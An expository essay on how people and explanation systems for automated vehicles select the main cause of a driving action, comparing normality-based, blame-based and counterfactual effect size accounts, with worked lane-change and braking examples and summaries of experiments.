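# How people and automated vehicles select the main cause of a driving action

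## Why a driving action has many causes and explanations name one

Causal selection is treating one cause of an event as more important than the others, even when everyone involved knows that the others contributed. Psychologists and philosophers have studied it mostly with examples of forest fires, office mishaps and games of chance. It also applies to driving, because almost everything a driver does has more than one cause. Researchers now build systems that tell passengers why an automated vehicle, meaning one whose software does some or all of the driving, acted as it did. The designers of these systems have to decide which cause to name.

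A car in the right-hand lane of a two-lane road moves into the left lane. The car ahead has slowed, and the speed limit is well above that car's speed. The left lane has a gap long enough to enter, and the route continues straight for another two kilometres, so the car doesn't need to prepare for an exit. If any one of these conditions were different, the lane change might not happen. Yet a passenger who asks why the car moved over will probably hear that the car in front slowed down, and will probably be satisfied with that answer.

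That exchange mixes the question of which factors influenced the lane change with the question of which one was the main cause. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, separate the two with the example of a forest fire. Lightning and oxygen both influenced the fire, so both are contributing causes, while the colour of the trees is not. People then select among the contributing causes when they say that the lightning caused the fire, although they know that fires need oxygen. Quillien and Lucas point out that someone could understand everything about how the fire started and still have no opinion about which factor was "more of a cause". They also treat selection as a matter of degree, and ask participants to rate every cause instead of picking one. An explanation in a moving car has to reduce such ratings to a few causes, often only one.

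### What counts as a contributing cause

Identifying causes usually starts with counterfactual dependence. A counterfactual is a way the situation could have gone but did not. An action depends counterfactually on a factor if it would not have happened without that factor. The "but-for" test checks for this dependence. For example, would the lane change have happened but for the slowing car?

People seem to apply something like this test without prompting. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) describes experiments with animations in which ball A strikes ball B and B rolls through a gate. One group of participants rated whether A caused B to go through, and another rated whether B would have missed the gate if A had not been there. Across 18 animations, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.96. Eye tracking showed that when participants had to answer a causal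 question, about a quarter of their rapid eye movements ended near the path B would have taken without A, compared with 8% when the question was only about where B ended up. These animations were much simpler than traffic, and each had only one candidate cause to judge.

A causal model records what depends on what, which helps when an action has several candidate causes. Its variables represent things that could have been different. Rules set the value of some variables from the values of others, and the remaining variables have probabilities instead. Quillien and Lucas use a game in which a player draws one ball from each of two boxes and wins only if both balls are coloured. One ball in ten is coloured in the first box and four in ten in the second, so the chance of winning is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. To work out what would have happened if a variable had been different, researchers change its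 value by hand, leave the rest of the model alone, and calculate the result. They call this an intervention.

Two invented cases put driving into this form. Engineers call the vehicle whose action needs explaining the ego vehicle.

In Case A, the ego vehicle changes lane if the car ahead slows and the left lane has a gap, and otherwise stays in its lane. The car ahead slows with probability 0.1, and the left lane has a gap with probability 0.8. Both happen, and the vehicle changes lane. The rule is $L = S \wedge G$, where $L$ (lane change), $S$ (slowing) and $G$ (gap) are each 1 if they happen and 0 if they don't. The slowing and the gap are joint causes because the action needed both. The literature also calls this structure conjunctive.

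In Case B, the ego vehicle brakes if a van is standing still ahead or a ball rolls into the road. The van has probability 0.5 and the ball 0.1. Again both happen, and the vehicle brakes. The rule is $R = V \vee B$, where $R$ is braking, $V$ is the van and $B$ is the ball. This structure is disjunctive, and the van and the ball are alternative causes because either would have been enough.

The two events in each case are independent, meaning that one makes the other neither more nor less likely. Their probabilities therefore multiply:

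| Which events happen | Case A: slowing (0.1), gap (0.8) | Case B: van (0.5), ball (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.08, lane change | 0.05, braking |
| First only | 0.02, no lane change | 0.45, braking |
| Second only | 0.72, no lane change | 0.05, braking |
| Neither | 0.18, no lane change | 0.45, no braking |

Overall, then, the lane change has a probability of 0.08 and the braking 0.55.

In Case A, the but-for test counts both the slowing car and the gap as contributing causes, because the vehicle would have stayed in its lane if either had been absent. The test fails in Case B. The vehicle would still have braked for the ball without the van, and for the van without the ball, so on a literal reading the test wrongly implies that neither caused the braking. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) describes the standard repair. A factor counts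 as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it under some suitable contingency, with other variables held at values they may not actually have had. If there had been no van, the braking would have depended on the ball, so the ball counts as a cause. The van counts by the same reasoning. Philosophers disagree about which contingencies to allow, but the accounts that the paper builds on all count both causes in cases like this one.

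Case B assumes that the van and the ball are both present when the vehicle begins to brake. If the vehicle was already braking for the van when the ball appeared, the ball was only a backup. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) gives the textbook example, in which an assassin poisons a drink while a colleague stands by to do it if the assassin does not. The colleague is a backup and does not cause the death.

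The models do not determine which cause is the main one. In Case A, the slowing and the gap have the same position in the rule, and so do the van and the ball in Case B. Only their probabilities differ, so any theory that prefers one cause over the other must use those probabilities or something outside the model.

### What selection does for people

If a causal model already supports predictions, interventions and answers to every what-if question, why do people pick out a main cause? Hitchcock and Knobe raise this question in *Cause and Norm*, against a tradition of philosophers who doubt that any cause deserves to be called the main one. The literature offers several answers, which do not always favour the same cause.

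The simplest reason to name one cause is brevity. Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, describe a view that places causal selection in conversation, where speakers mention the cause that stands out in the context and leave out what everybody takes for granted. They do not claim to have established this view, and they argue that the usual experiments are poorly suited to testing it. Harding and colleagues give an example of how a listener can fill in what a short answer omits. Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she replies that she was just in Rome. Bob can infer that Rome was sunny and that Alice spent time outdoors. If he knew that it had rained there all week, the same answer would explain much less. In Case A, "the car ahead slowed" works in this way for a passenger who knows that the vehicle only moves into a free lane, because the passenger can infer from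 the move that there was a gap.

A second answer is that people select causes that would have the same effect in other situations. Hitchcock (2012) argues in *Portable Causal Dependence* that a central function of causal claims is to highlight dependence that carries over to new contexts. Quillien and Lucas similarly describe oxygen as a poor candidate for the cause of a fire, because oxygen is nearly always present and fires are not. The same reasoning applies to Case A, where a lane change follows eight times in ten when the car ahead slows, but one time in ten when the left lane has a gap. Someone who remembers the slowing has therefore learned more that is useful on other roads.

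Hitchcock and Knobe argue that the concept of a cause is worth having because the criteria people use to name causes tend to pick out good places to intervene. A student who fails a test could truthfully say that she would have passed if a lion had eaten the teacher, or if she had drunk less the night before, but only the second thought is useful to her. Hitchcock and Knobe do not suppose that people consciously look for the best place to intervene. *Looking back to plan ahead* formally develops the related proposal that judgments about what caused past outcomes help people build a stock of effective actions for the future.

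Portability and intervention can lead to different choices of cause, though. An engineer who wants the vehicle in Case A to change lane less often cannot stop other cars from slowing, but she can lengthen the gap that the software requires. The gap is therefore the useful cause for her to know about, even though the slowing is the better predictor.

Responsibility also affects which cause people name. A collision between two cars at a crossing requires both drivers to be there, but people say that the driver who ran the red light caused it. Gerstenberg finds the same link in judgments of credit, where participants hold a helper more responsible for someone's success the more likely it is that the person would have failed without help. Bebb and Beebee caution that a court may need to establish what harm a defendant's negligence caused before it asks whether the defendant is culpable, and that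 this first step needs a notion of cause that does not already include blame.

Most of the argument here is that people's choices of cause look useful for these purposes. This makes it plausible that the purposes explain the choices, but people could make useful choices for other reasons.

### Passengers, engineers and investigators

Automated vehicles make the problem harder because people with different needs ask about the same action. In the doctoral thesis *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza (2022) argues that explanations have to be intelligible to the people who receive them. Omeiza takes the word "intelligible", meaning easy to understand, from Article 12 of the European Union's data protection regulation. A heat map of the camera pixels that most influenced a neural network may help an expert, but it would tell a passenger little in time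 to be useful. Lay users may prefer an answer that needs little background knowledge, while developers want technical detail about how the system works.

Investigators need a comprehensive and faithful account of what the vehicle detected and which rules and signs it acted on. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the action. Omeiza cites the International Telecommunication Union's "Molly problem", in which an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a young girl who is crossing the road alone, and nobody sees it happen. A short list of causes can be enough for a passenger, but it would mislead investigators of this crash if it omitted the decisive factor.

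A complete list of the factors behind a driving action could run to hundreds. For the thesis, annotators labelled road users and traffic lights in video of 811 driving actions, each lasting about two to four seconds. They attached 115,476 labels, or roughly 140 per action. Many of these labels mark the same object in successive frames, so there are far fewer distinct factors. But the labels cover only what annotators could see and thought worth marking. They leave out the vehicle's speed, its route, the traffic rules and the raw readings of its sensors.

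Some of the selection therefore happens before anyone asks a question. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an automated taxi in which a language model decides whether to offer the passenger an explanation. The language model receives the passenger's latest request, the manoeuvre, and a short summary of the scene. The summary lists the speed and speed limit, the type of area, the distance to the vehicle in front, the distance and colour of the next traffic light, and the distance to the next pedestrian crossing. It sensibly ignores objects more than 50 metres away, to keep attention on near-term safety. But the listed items include neither the state of the neighbouring lane nor loose objects in the road, so the summary would omit the gap in Case A and the ball in Case B, however much they influenced the vehicle.

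### A driving instructor thinks aloud

One way to see how a skilled driver chooses which cause to name is to have him say what he is thinking as he drives. In *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) did this with an advanced driving instructor in a sensor-equipped car in London. Such commentary is an established training technique, and the instructor had used it before. The researchers analysed three one-hour videos containing 87 stops, 31 lane changes to the right, 29 to the left, and many stretches of moving ahead.

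His comments mostly followed one order. He first said what type of road user he saw, what it was doing and where it was. Then he announced his plan, sometimes with the traffic rule behind it. Once the manoeuvre was over and the car was moving steadily, he made general remarks about the road or the buildings. When there was a lot to observe, he picked out what the researchers call the most interesting and relevant items. He also volunteered counterfactuals, such as that if he had tried to go around a bus, he would have come up behind a vehicle already there. The most common causes of stops were traffic lights, crossing pedestrians and standing queues. The most common causes of lane changes were getting past a parked or slower vehicle, reaching a faster lane, and returning to his usual lane.

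The commentary comes from one man professionally trained to say the right things, so it is weak evidence about drivers in general. It does show that fluent commentary is selective even when the speaker has an hour to fill. The annotation scheme in the thesis has separate tags for whether a road user influenced the car's action and whether the instructor mentioned it. The influence tag, however, records an annotator's opinion rather than a measured effect on the driver.

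Omeiza and colleagues then built software to comment in the same style. They reduced each video frame to five features: the main road user in the car's own lane, in the oncoming lane and in the adjacent lane going the same way, plus the traffic light and the car's next planned action. They trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) on 80% of 2,755 sampled frames to predict whether the car would stop, move, or change lane to the right or left. It was correct on 75% of the remaining frames, and predicted stopping and moving better than lane changes.

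To explain a prediction, the software takes a representative tree among those that voted for the winning action and lists the conditions along its path. Each condition is a candidate cause. The software scores the candidates by their SHAP values, a measure of how much a feature $i$ shifts the prediction $M$, averaged over the possible sets $T$ of the other features:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{T \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \binom{N-1}{|T|}^{-1}\left[M(T\cup\{i\}) - M(T)\right]$$

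Here $N$ is the number of features and $F$ is the set of all features. The explanation includes the top-scoring cause and any other cause whose score is less than 50% below it. If the top score were 0.4, the explanation would include a cause scoring 0.25 but not one scoring 0.15. In one test scene, the car stopped behind a stationary vehicle at a red light, and the software named only the light.

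Twenty people with UK driving experience judged the explanations for twelve four-second clips, three for each action. On average, 14 of the 20 rated the explanation fully correct for stops, but only 2.3 did for lane changes to the right. Part of this drop came from prediction rather than selection, because the forest sometimes predicted the wrong action and the software then explained something the car had not done. Another failure came in a clip where the car moved left because its lane ran into roadside buildings. The software gave a plan to move right afterwards as the reason. No feature represented buildings, so no scoring rule could have found the cause.

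When a lane held several road users, the researchers had also chosen among them by hand, keeping only the one they judged most influential based on size and proximity. This was a crude substitute for the instructor's sense of what was relevant. If the van and the ball in Case B were equally close, this method would keep the van because it is bigger, even if a person would name the ball.

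## The view that the main cause is the abnormal one

Choosing between the van and the ball by size and distance ignores the fact that balls seldom roll into roads. Many writers on causation hold that when people know several factors contributed to an event, they pick the one that departs from what normally happens as the main cause.

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the classic statement of this view, the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that the cause is an abnormal condition that makes the difference between this occasion and the ordinary occasions on which nothing happened. The choice depends partly on who is asking. *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992) repeats their example of a man with stomach ulcers who gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife might cite the parsnips, while his doctor would more likely cite the ulcers. Germund Hesslow wrote in 1988 that an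 explanation accounts for the difference between this case and some other case, so it leaves out any factor present in both. The wife and the doctor give different answers because she compares today with other days, while the doctor compares her husband with other people who eat parsnips.

In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe turned the idea into a claim about what people imagine. Any event could have gone differently in endless ways, but people consider only a few of them, and Hitchcock and Knobe propose that norms determine which ones. When something abnormal happens, people tend to imagine the normal thing happening instead, and then notice whether the outcome would have changed. A passenger in Case A can easily imagine the car ahead keeping its speed, because cars usually do, but is less likely to imagine a left lane with no gap. The passenger therefore considers what would have happened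 without the slowing, and notices that the outcome would have been different.

Abnormality is a matter of degree, and a factor that never varies may not enter the comparison. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward cites experiments by Cheng and Novick (1991) in which people did not call a constantly present factor a cause at all. He therefore replaces the usual example of oxygen in a fire with dry leaves, which are common but not universal. The gap in Case A resembles the leaves, while the road surface is more like the oxygen.

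### What is usual and what the rules require

The word "normal" can refer to a statistical norm, which concerns how often something happens, or a prescriptive norm, which concerns what ought to happen. The two often differ in traffic. On a motorway where nearly everyone drives faster than the limit, speeding is statistically normal but prescriptively abnormal. An automated vehicle that keeps to the limit there is doing the right thing, but its behavior is unusual. Hitchcock and Knobe add norms of proper functioning, which a brake light violates when it fails to come on.

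In the best-known experiment on prescriptive norms, which does not involve driving, Knobe and Fraser (2008, *Causal judgment and moral judgment*) told participants about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups usually take them. One Monday an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to take down an important message. Participants rated their agreement that one of the two people caused the problem, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average for the professor was 5.2, while participants on the whole disagreed that the assistant caused the problem.

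Taking a pen was equally usual for both people, so frequency cannot explain the difference, but something else about professors might. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, describe a follow-up that tested this by keeping the professor and changing the rule. When the story allowed everyone to take pens, participants were less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. They also describe a study by Roxborough and Cumby (2009) that set the two kinds of norm against each other. The assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, and the professors were forbidden to but always did. Participants still tended to name the professor, so here the rule affected their judgments more than the frequency did.

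Icard and colleagues treat an event as abnormal to the extent that it violates either kind of norm, but they leave open how people combine the two. This omission is a problem for traffic, since many of the events a vehicle reacts to are both forbidden and common.

### How one cause's abnormality weakens another

In the American case of Carter v. Towne (1870), a seller supplied gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could reach it, and the child found it and was injured. The court held that the seller was not the cause because the mother and aunt had been negligent. The seller's conduct would have been the same if they had been careful.

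In *Causal superseding*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) tested whether ordinary judgments work like this. They reasoned that the sale was enough to cause the injury only because the adults were careless. Carelessness violates a norm, so people readily imagine the adults being careful, in which case the sale would not have led to the injury. This makes the link between the sale and the injury seem fragile, so the seller seems like less of a cause.

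In each of their four experiments, they kept one contributing event the same and made a second event either normal or abnormal. Participants then rated, on the same 1-to-7 scale, how far the unchanged event caused the outcome:

| Story | How the causes combine | Rating when the second event is normal | Rating when it is abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sue buys one bookend; Bill buys or steals its pair | Joint | 4.40 | 3.37 |
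| Two colleagues log on at once, one perhaps against the rules | Joint | 4.12 | 2.13 |
| Two people set off a motion detector that needs both | Joint | 4.11 | 2.46 |
| Either person sets off the motion detector | Alternative | 4.62 | 4.53 |
| A player needs heads and a high enough dice roll | Joint | 5.19 | 2.88 |
| A player needs heads or a high enough dice roll | Alternative | 4.27 | 4.46 |

In the dice game, "abnormal" meant only unlikely. The player had to roll more than 11 with two dice instead of more than 2, and no one broke a rule. The effect was as clear there as in the stories about misconduct. It also disappeared, as predicted, when either cause alone was enough to produce the outcome. If Suzy can set off the detector alone, imagining that Billy stayed at home does not weaken the connection between her and the alarm.

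The same reasoning applies to Case A. On a road where the left lane hardly ever has a gap, the car ahead should seem less responsible for the lane change, even if it slows in the same way. A system that scores each road user separately would miss this effect.

### Blame as a rival explanation

Alicke had argued in 1992 that people's reasons for choosing a cause are less impartial. In the first study in *Culpable Causation*, 174 students read about a car accident. John was driving at about 40 mph in a 30-mph zone when he hit another car at an intersection and injured its driver. Half of the students read that he was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and the other half read that he was hiding a vial of cocaine from them. Every version also included a second contributing cause, either oil on the road, a tree branch covering a stop sign, or another driver who ran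 a stop sign. The students completed the sentence "The primary cause of this accident was" and could list only one cause.

Of the 87 students who read about the present, 43 named John's behaviour as the main cause, compared with 69 of the 87 who read about the cocaine. When the other driver had run a stop sign, the counts were 8 of 29 for the present and 17 of 29 for the cocaine. John's speed and the collision were the same with either motive. The students also rated how far John was the cause on a scale from 0 to 10, and the averages were 5.70 for the present and 6.50 for the cocaine. The motive evidently made more difference when students had to name one cause than it did in the ratings.

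Alicke concluded that people pick the most blameworthy contributing act as the main cause, partly to mark the person who did it as a wrongdoer. A defender of the normality view can reply that speeding home to hide cocaine is further from how things should go than speeding home to hide a present, so people more readily imagine it not happening. This reply works only if the motive counts as part of the abnormal event, because the driver broke the same rule by speeding in both stories.

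Alicke's second study shows how hard the two views are to separate. Its 290 participants read about Robert, who missed a concert because four mishaps each delayed him by the same amount of time. They listed three ways the events could have gone differently so that he would have arrived in time. They cited a police stop 57 times when the police had stopped Robert for speeding, but at most 34 times when the police had stopped him by mistake. Alicke counted this as evidence for the blame view. But participants were listing alternatives, so their answers show that people find it easier to imagine a violation not happening, which Hitchcock and Knobe's account depends on.

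Hitchcock and Knobe tried to separate the views with a story that ends well. A doctor approves a drug that the hospital has banned, and the patient recovers without side effects. Participants rated the doctor as more of a cause of the recovery than the pharmacist, who had also signed off. Nobody deserves blame for a recovery, so Hitchcock and Knobe attributed the difference to the broken rule. Alicke, Rose and Bloom, in *Causation, Norm Violation and Culpable Control*, reply that people can still disapprove of the doctor. On their account, people who form a bad impression of someone want to blame that person, and then exaggerate the person's causal role to justify the blame. A good outcome would weaken this process but not remove it. They therefore predict that a rule-breaking doctor will seem more of a cause if the patient dies than if the patient recovers, while the outcome should matter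 little for a doctor who follows the rules.

The other experiments give this prediction mixed support. Kominsky and colleagues varied the story about the two colleagues so that the simultaneous log-on deleted either dangerous viruses or important customer information. Breaking the rule raised Billy's average rating from 3.97 to 5.98, and the increase did not differ reliably between the two outcomes. Icard and colleagues, however, found a smaller increase in their only story with a good outcome, and they suggest that people may be reluctant to credit wrongdoers with good results. Both processes could well be at work.

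Alicke and colleagues partly agree with Hitchcock and Knobe. They accept that norm violations almost certainly drive people's choice of cause when no human agent is involved, and when nobody has behaved badly or done harm. These cases include much of what an automated vehicle has to explain, such as slow traffic, fallen branches and balls in the road. The disagreement matters most for crashes and near misses.

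*Two types of typicality* takes a third position, that when people say what someone caused, they usually mean something closer to who is responsible. If so, participants who rated the professor highly may have been answering a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask. Supporters have cited findings that moral violations affected judgments of people but not of objects, and that what the people knew also mattered. *Causation and norms of proper functioning* replies that norms do affect judgments of objects if they concern how the objects should work. It also reports that people's judgments of which alternatives are relevant follow the same pattern as their causal judgments. Although nobody holds a traffic light morally responsible, people could then judge a faulty one to be a cause much as they would a careless driver.

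Most of these experiments use joint causes, for which both accounts predict that the rule-breaker will get the higher rating. Telling the accounts apart requires a case where their predictions differ, and a mathematical version of the normality view provided one.

### Turning normality into a score

Icard and Knobe (2016), in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, proposed that people judge a cause by randomly imagining many versions of an event, with normal versions imagined more often. Sampling propensity is the probability that a person imagines a given event in one of these versions. Icard and colleagues assume that this probability rises with normality of either kind but do not say how to calculate it.

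Quillien and Lucas take an equation for it from a model by Lucas and Kemp (2015) of how people answer what-if questions:

$$SP(x) = s\,\delta(x) + (1-s)\,Pr(x)$$

$Pr(x)$ is the ordinary probability of event $x$, and $\delta(x)$ is 1 if $x$ happened and 0 if it did not. The parameter $s$, between 0 and 1, is the probability that a person imagining an alternative keeps the event as it happened. Otherwise, the person redraws it from its ordinary probability. People therefore ignore what happened if $s$ is 0 and imagine no change if $s$ is 1. Lucas and Kemp's model matched people's answers better than versions that relied only on ordinary probability or ignored it.

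With $s = 0.73$, the sampling propensity of the slowing car in Case A is 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.757. Cars slow in this way only one time in ten, but because the car did slow on this occasion, people would imagine it slowing in about three versions out of four.

The equation has no term for rules. Applying it to a driver who runs a red light would require replacing $Pr(x)$ with a number that also reflects how wrong the act is, and no agreed method exists for finding that number.

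The necessity-sufficiency model of Icard and colleagues uses these propensities to score a cause $C$. It combines two tests:

- Necessity is 1 if, with everything else as it actually was, removing $C$ would have prevented the outcome. It is 0 if the outcome would have happened anyway.
- Sufficiency is the probability that $C$ would bring about the outcome when the other circumstances are free to vary.

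The tests treat the surroundings differently on purpose. A cause can be necessary thanks to some accident of the situation and lose little by it, but a cause that is sufficient only by accident seems weak. The score is a weighted average:

$$\text{score}(C) = \bigl(1-SP(C)\bigr)\cdot\text{necessity}(C) + SP(C)\cdot\text{sufficiency}(C)$$

The weights come from an imagined procedure in which a person pictures versions of the event. If $C$ is absent from a version, the person checks whether the outcome also fails to happen, with everything else as it was. If $C$ is present, the person lets the other causes vary and checks whether the outcome still happens. The score is the proportion of these checks in which the answer is yes. Icard and colleagues did not test whether people sample this way, and they point out that the formula could describe the judgments correctly even if people do not.

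For two joint causes $C$ and $A$, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is $SP(A)$, so the score of $C$ is $1 - SP(C) + SP(C)\cdot SP(A)$. The score falls as $C$ becomes more normal and rises as $A$ becomes more normal, which matches the experiments with the pens and the colleagues. For two alternative causes, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the score is $SP(C)$ and does not depend on the other cause, as in the second version of the motion detector. None of the earlier measures of causal strength that Icard and colleagues examined reproduced more than two of these three patterns.

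If the score of an alternative cause is just its sampling propensity, as in the last result, then making that cause more abnormal should lower its rating. Icard and colleagues call this "abnormal deflation". It is the opposite of what one would expect from Hart and Honoré's view.

They tested it in two experiments that varied whether Billy's action, or in the second experiment an event, was normal. The first used broken rules, with 426 participants after exclusions, and the second used unlikely events, with 370. These are the average ratings of the event that varied:

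| Kind of norm | Joint causes: normal | Joint causes: abnormal | Alternative causes: normal | Alternative causes: abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | 3.37 | 5.61 | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Statistical | 4.58 | 5.58 | 4.67 | 3.89 |

Participants rated Billy as more of a cause of the alarm when he broke the rule if both people had to be in the room, but as less of a cause if one person was enough. An account based on blame has difficulty explaining the second result, because Billy got the lower rating when he had behaved worse. The drop was under one point in both experiments, and in the second the researchers excluded 110 of 480 participants for failing questions about the story. Still, the drop appeared for both kinds of norm, and Icard and colleagues had derived it from the formula. They conclude that blame cannot be the whole explanation, though it may have some influence.

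### The scores for Cases A and B

The table applies the model to the two driving cases with $s = 0.73$.

| Cause | Probability | Sampling propensity | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: car ahead slows | 0.1 | 0.757 | 1 | 0.946 | 0.96 |
| Case A: left lane has a gap | 0.8 | 0.946 | 1 | 0.757 | 0.77 |
| Case B: van standing ahead | 0.5 | 0.865 | 0 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Case B: ball rolls into road | 0.1 | 0.757 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 |

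In Case A the rarer cause, the slowing of the car ahead, scores higher because people imagine it absent more often. If a passenger imagines 1,000 versions of the lane change, the car ahead fails to slow in 243 of them. All 243 count in favour of the slowing, because without it the vehicle stays in its lane. The car does slow in the other 757, and about 716 of those also count because the left lane has a gap. The slowing therefore scores 243 + 716 = 959 out of 1,000. The same calculation for the gap gives 54 + 716 = 770, because the passenger imagines a left lane without a gap only 54 times.

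In Case B, either cause is enough for the braking, so imagining one away doesn't change the outcome. Only imagined versions that contain a cause support it as the main cause, and people imagine the van more often than the ball because vans stand there more often. Under the model, the van is therefore the main cause, although someone who expected it to be the abnormal event would have picked the ball.

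These scores are calculated from invented probabilities, and no one has asked participants about the two cases. The value of $s$, 0.73, comes from Quillien and Lucas, who found that it worked best for their own rival formula. The necessity-sufficiency model fitted their data best with $s = 0.15$. At 0.15, the slowing still scores 0.96 but the gap drops to 0.37, and the van and the ball score 0.58 and 0.24. In both cases, the difference between the two scores is $(1-s)$ times the difference between the two probabilities, so a larger $s$ narrows the lead but never reverses it.

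How normal a cause is also seems to stop mattering when either the van or the ball was only a backup. Woodward cites work by Cheng and colleagues using simulated collisions, in which the cause that acted first received the highest possible rating and the backup received zero, however common each was. People who feel sure that the ball caused the braking may be picturing a vehicle that had not yet reacted to the van.

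### What the formula does not settle

Icard and colleagues give necessity more weight when the cause is rare. An earlier measure by the computer scientist Judea Pearl also combines necessity and sufficiency but, roughly speaking, gives necessity more weight when the cause is common. Woodward notes that Pearl's weights would not produce abnormal deflation, and asks what makes Icard and colleagues' weights reasonable, apart from their agreement with the data.

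One answer is that people look for the best place to intervene. In Case B, keeping vans off that stretch of road would cut the probability of braking from 0.55 to 0.1, while keeping balls away would cut it only to 0.5. Another answer, which Woodward credits to Patricia Cheng, is that people choose between alternative causes as if making a diagnosis. A doctor who knows that either of two diseases could produce a symptom, and has no other information, should suspect the more common one. Someone who felt the vehicle brake without seeing the road should likewise guess that there was a van. Woodward admits that it is a little odd for people to reason this way when they know that both causes were present. The intervention account is similarly odd, since it implies that people judge a past event by what would work in future ones.

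At least one experimental result goes against the formula. Woodward describes animations by Gerstenberg and Icard (2020) in which two balls roll towards a third, and barriers sometimes stop them. When the third ball needed hits from both balls to pass through a gate, and both hit it, participants overwhelmingly chose the ball that the barrier usually stopped as the cause. When one hit was enough, they chose the ball that usually got past its barrier. Both results fit the formula, and neither involves people who could be blamed. But when the barriers stopped both balls, so that the third ball missed the gate, participants split evenly. Either blockage was enough to prevent success, so the formula predicts a preference for the more usual one. A passenger who asks why the vehicle did *not* change lane is asking about a case of this kind. If neither the slowing nor the gap had occurred in Case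 A, the formula would favour the absence of slowing, but people might have no preference.

A common condition can also matter more than its score suggests. Woodward's example is malnutrition, which leads to death in combination with any one of many infections. The formula selects the particular infection because it is rarer, and a coroner would probably do the same. Someone trying to prevent deaths should choose the malnutrition, because another infection could easily have killed the patient instead. Similarly, a vehicle that habitually follows too closely will brake hard for one small surprise after another, and each time the formula will select the surprise rather than the short following distance.

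Woodward does not think any of this makes causation itself depend on norms. Selecting the main cause is one kind of causal judgment, and others do not depend on how common a cause is. For example, the probability that a poison kills someone who swallows it does not depend on how many people swallow it. Similarly, how hard a vehicle brakes for a ball need not depend on how often balls roll into the road, even if a passenger's choice of the ball or the van as the main cause does.

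## The view that the main cause has the largest average effect

Another way to rank the causes of a driving action is by the average difference each one makes across the many ways the drive could have gone. Scientists do something similar when they study how exercise affects heart rate. They vary the exercise across many people, measure heart rates, and report an effect size. *When do we think that X caused Y?* (Quillien, 2020) proposes that people judge the causes of a single event in much the same way. A single event provides only one observation, which is not enough to calculate an effect size. *Causal judgment in the wild* (Quillien and Barlev, 2022) describes the proposed solution, in which people imagine alternatives to the event and use them as the missing observations.

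This view is called the counterfactual effect size model. In Quillien's first version, people imagine alternatives based only on their probability. Quillien and Lucas kept the formula but replaced the probabilities with sampling propensities, so that the alternatives also stay close to what happened.

### From imagined alternatives to a score

The score of a candidate cause $C$ for an outcome $E$ takes four steps.

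1. Imagine many versions of the situation. Draw each independent factor according to its sampling propensity, and let the rules of the causal model fix everything else.
2. Give each version a twin, in which $C$ takes a newly drawn value. Nothing else changes except what $C$ itself influences.
3. Wherever $C$ differs between a version and its twin, divide the change in $E$ by the change in $C$. If both are events that either happen or don't, and $C$ promotes $E$, the result is 1 when $E$ comes and goes with $C$, and 0 when $E$ stays as it was.
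4. Average these results, then multiply by the standard deviation of $C$ divided by the standard deviation of $E$.

As a formula, with $n$ pairs in which $C$ changes:

$$k_{C\to E} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\Delta E}{\Delta C}\right)_i\cdot\frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_E}$$

The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how much something varies across the imagined versions. For an event with probability $p$, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest when the event happens half the time and zero when it always happens. Quillien includes the ratio so that units don't matter, since temperature should be no stronger a cause when measured in Fahrenheit than in Celsius. A car slowing down has no units, but the ratio still matters because it lowers the score of any factor that people hardly ever imagine differently.

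With two independent causes, the formula reduces to something short. Let $p$ be the sampling propensity of the candidate and $q$ that of the other cause. If they are joint causes, changing the candidate changes the outcome only when the other cause is present, so the average effect is $q$. The outcome itself happens with probability $pq$. The score is therefore

$$q\cdot\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{pq(1-pq)}}=\sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{1-pq}}$$

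If they are alternative causes, changing the candidate matters only when the other cause is absent, so the average effect is $1-q$. The outcome fails to happen only when both are absent, which has probability $(1-p)(1-q)$. This gives

$$(1-q)\cdot\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)\,[1-(1-p)(1-q)]}}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-q)}{1-(1-p)(1-q)}}$$

When an action requires both causes, a cause thus scores higher if it is rare and the other is common. These conditions are reversed when either cause alone is enough.

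### The scores for Cases A and B

The sampling propensities for the two driving cases are the ones used for the necessity-sufficiency model, with $s = 0.73$.

| Cause | Sampling propensity | Average effect | Ratio of standard deviations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: car ahead slows | 0.757 | 0.946 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Case A: left lane has a gap | 0.946 | 0.757 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Case B: van standing ahead | 0.865 | 0.243 | 1.92 | 0.47 |
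| Case B: ball rolls into road | 0.757 | 0.135 | 2.41 | 0.33 |

In Case A, a passenger who imagines 1,000 versions includes a gap in 946 of them. In those 946, the vehicle changes lane only if the car ahead slows. In the 757 versions where the car ahead slows, the vehicle changes lane only if there is a gap. The average effects are therefore fairly close, and most of the difference between 0.90 and 0.38 comes from the ratio in the fourth step. The passenger so rarely imagines the left lane without a gap that the gap can account for little of the variation in what the vehicle does.

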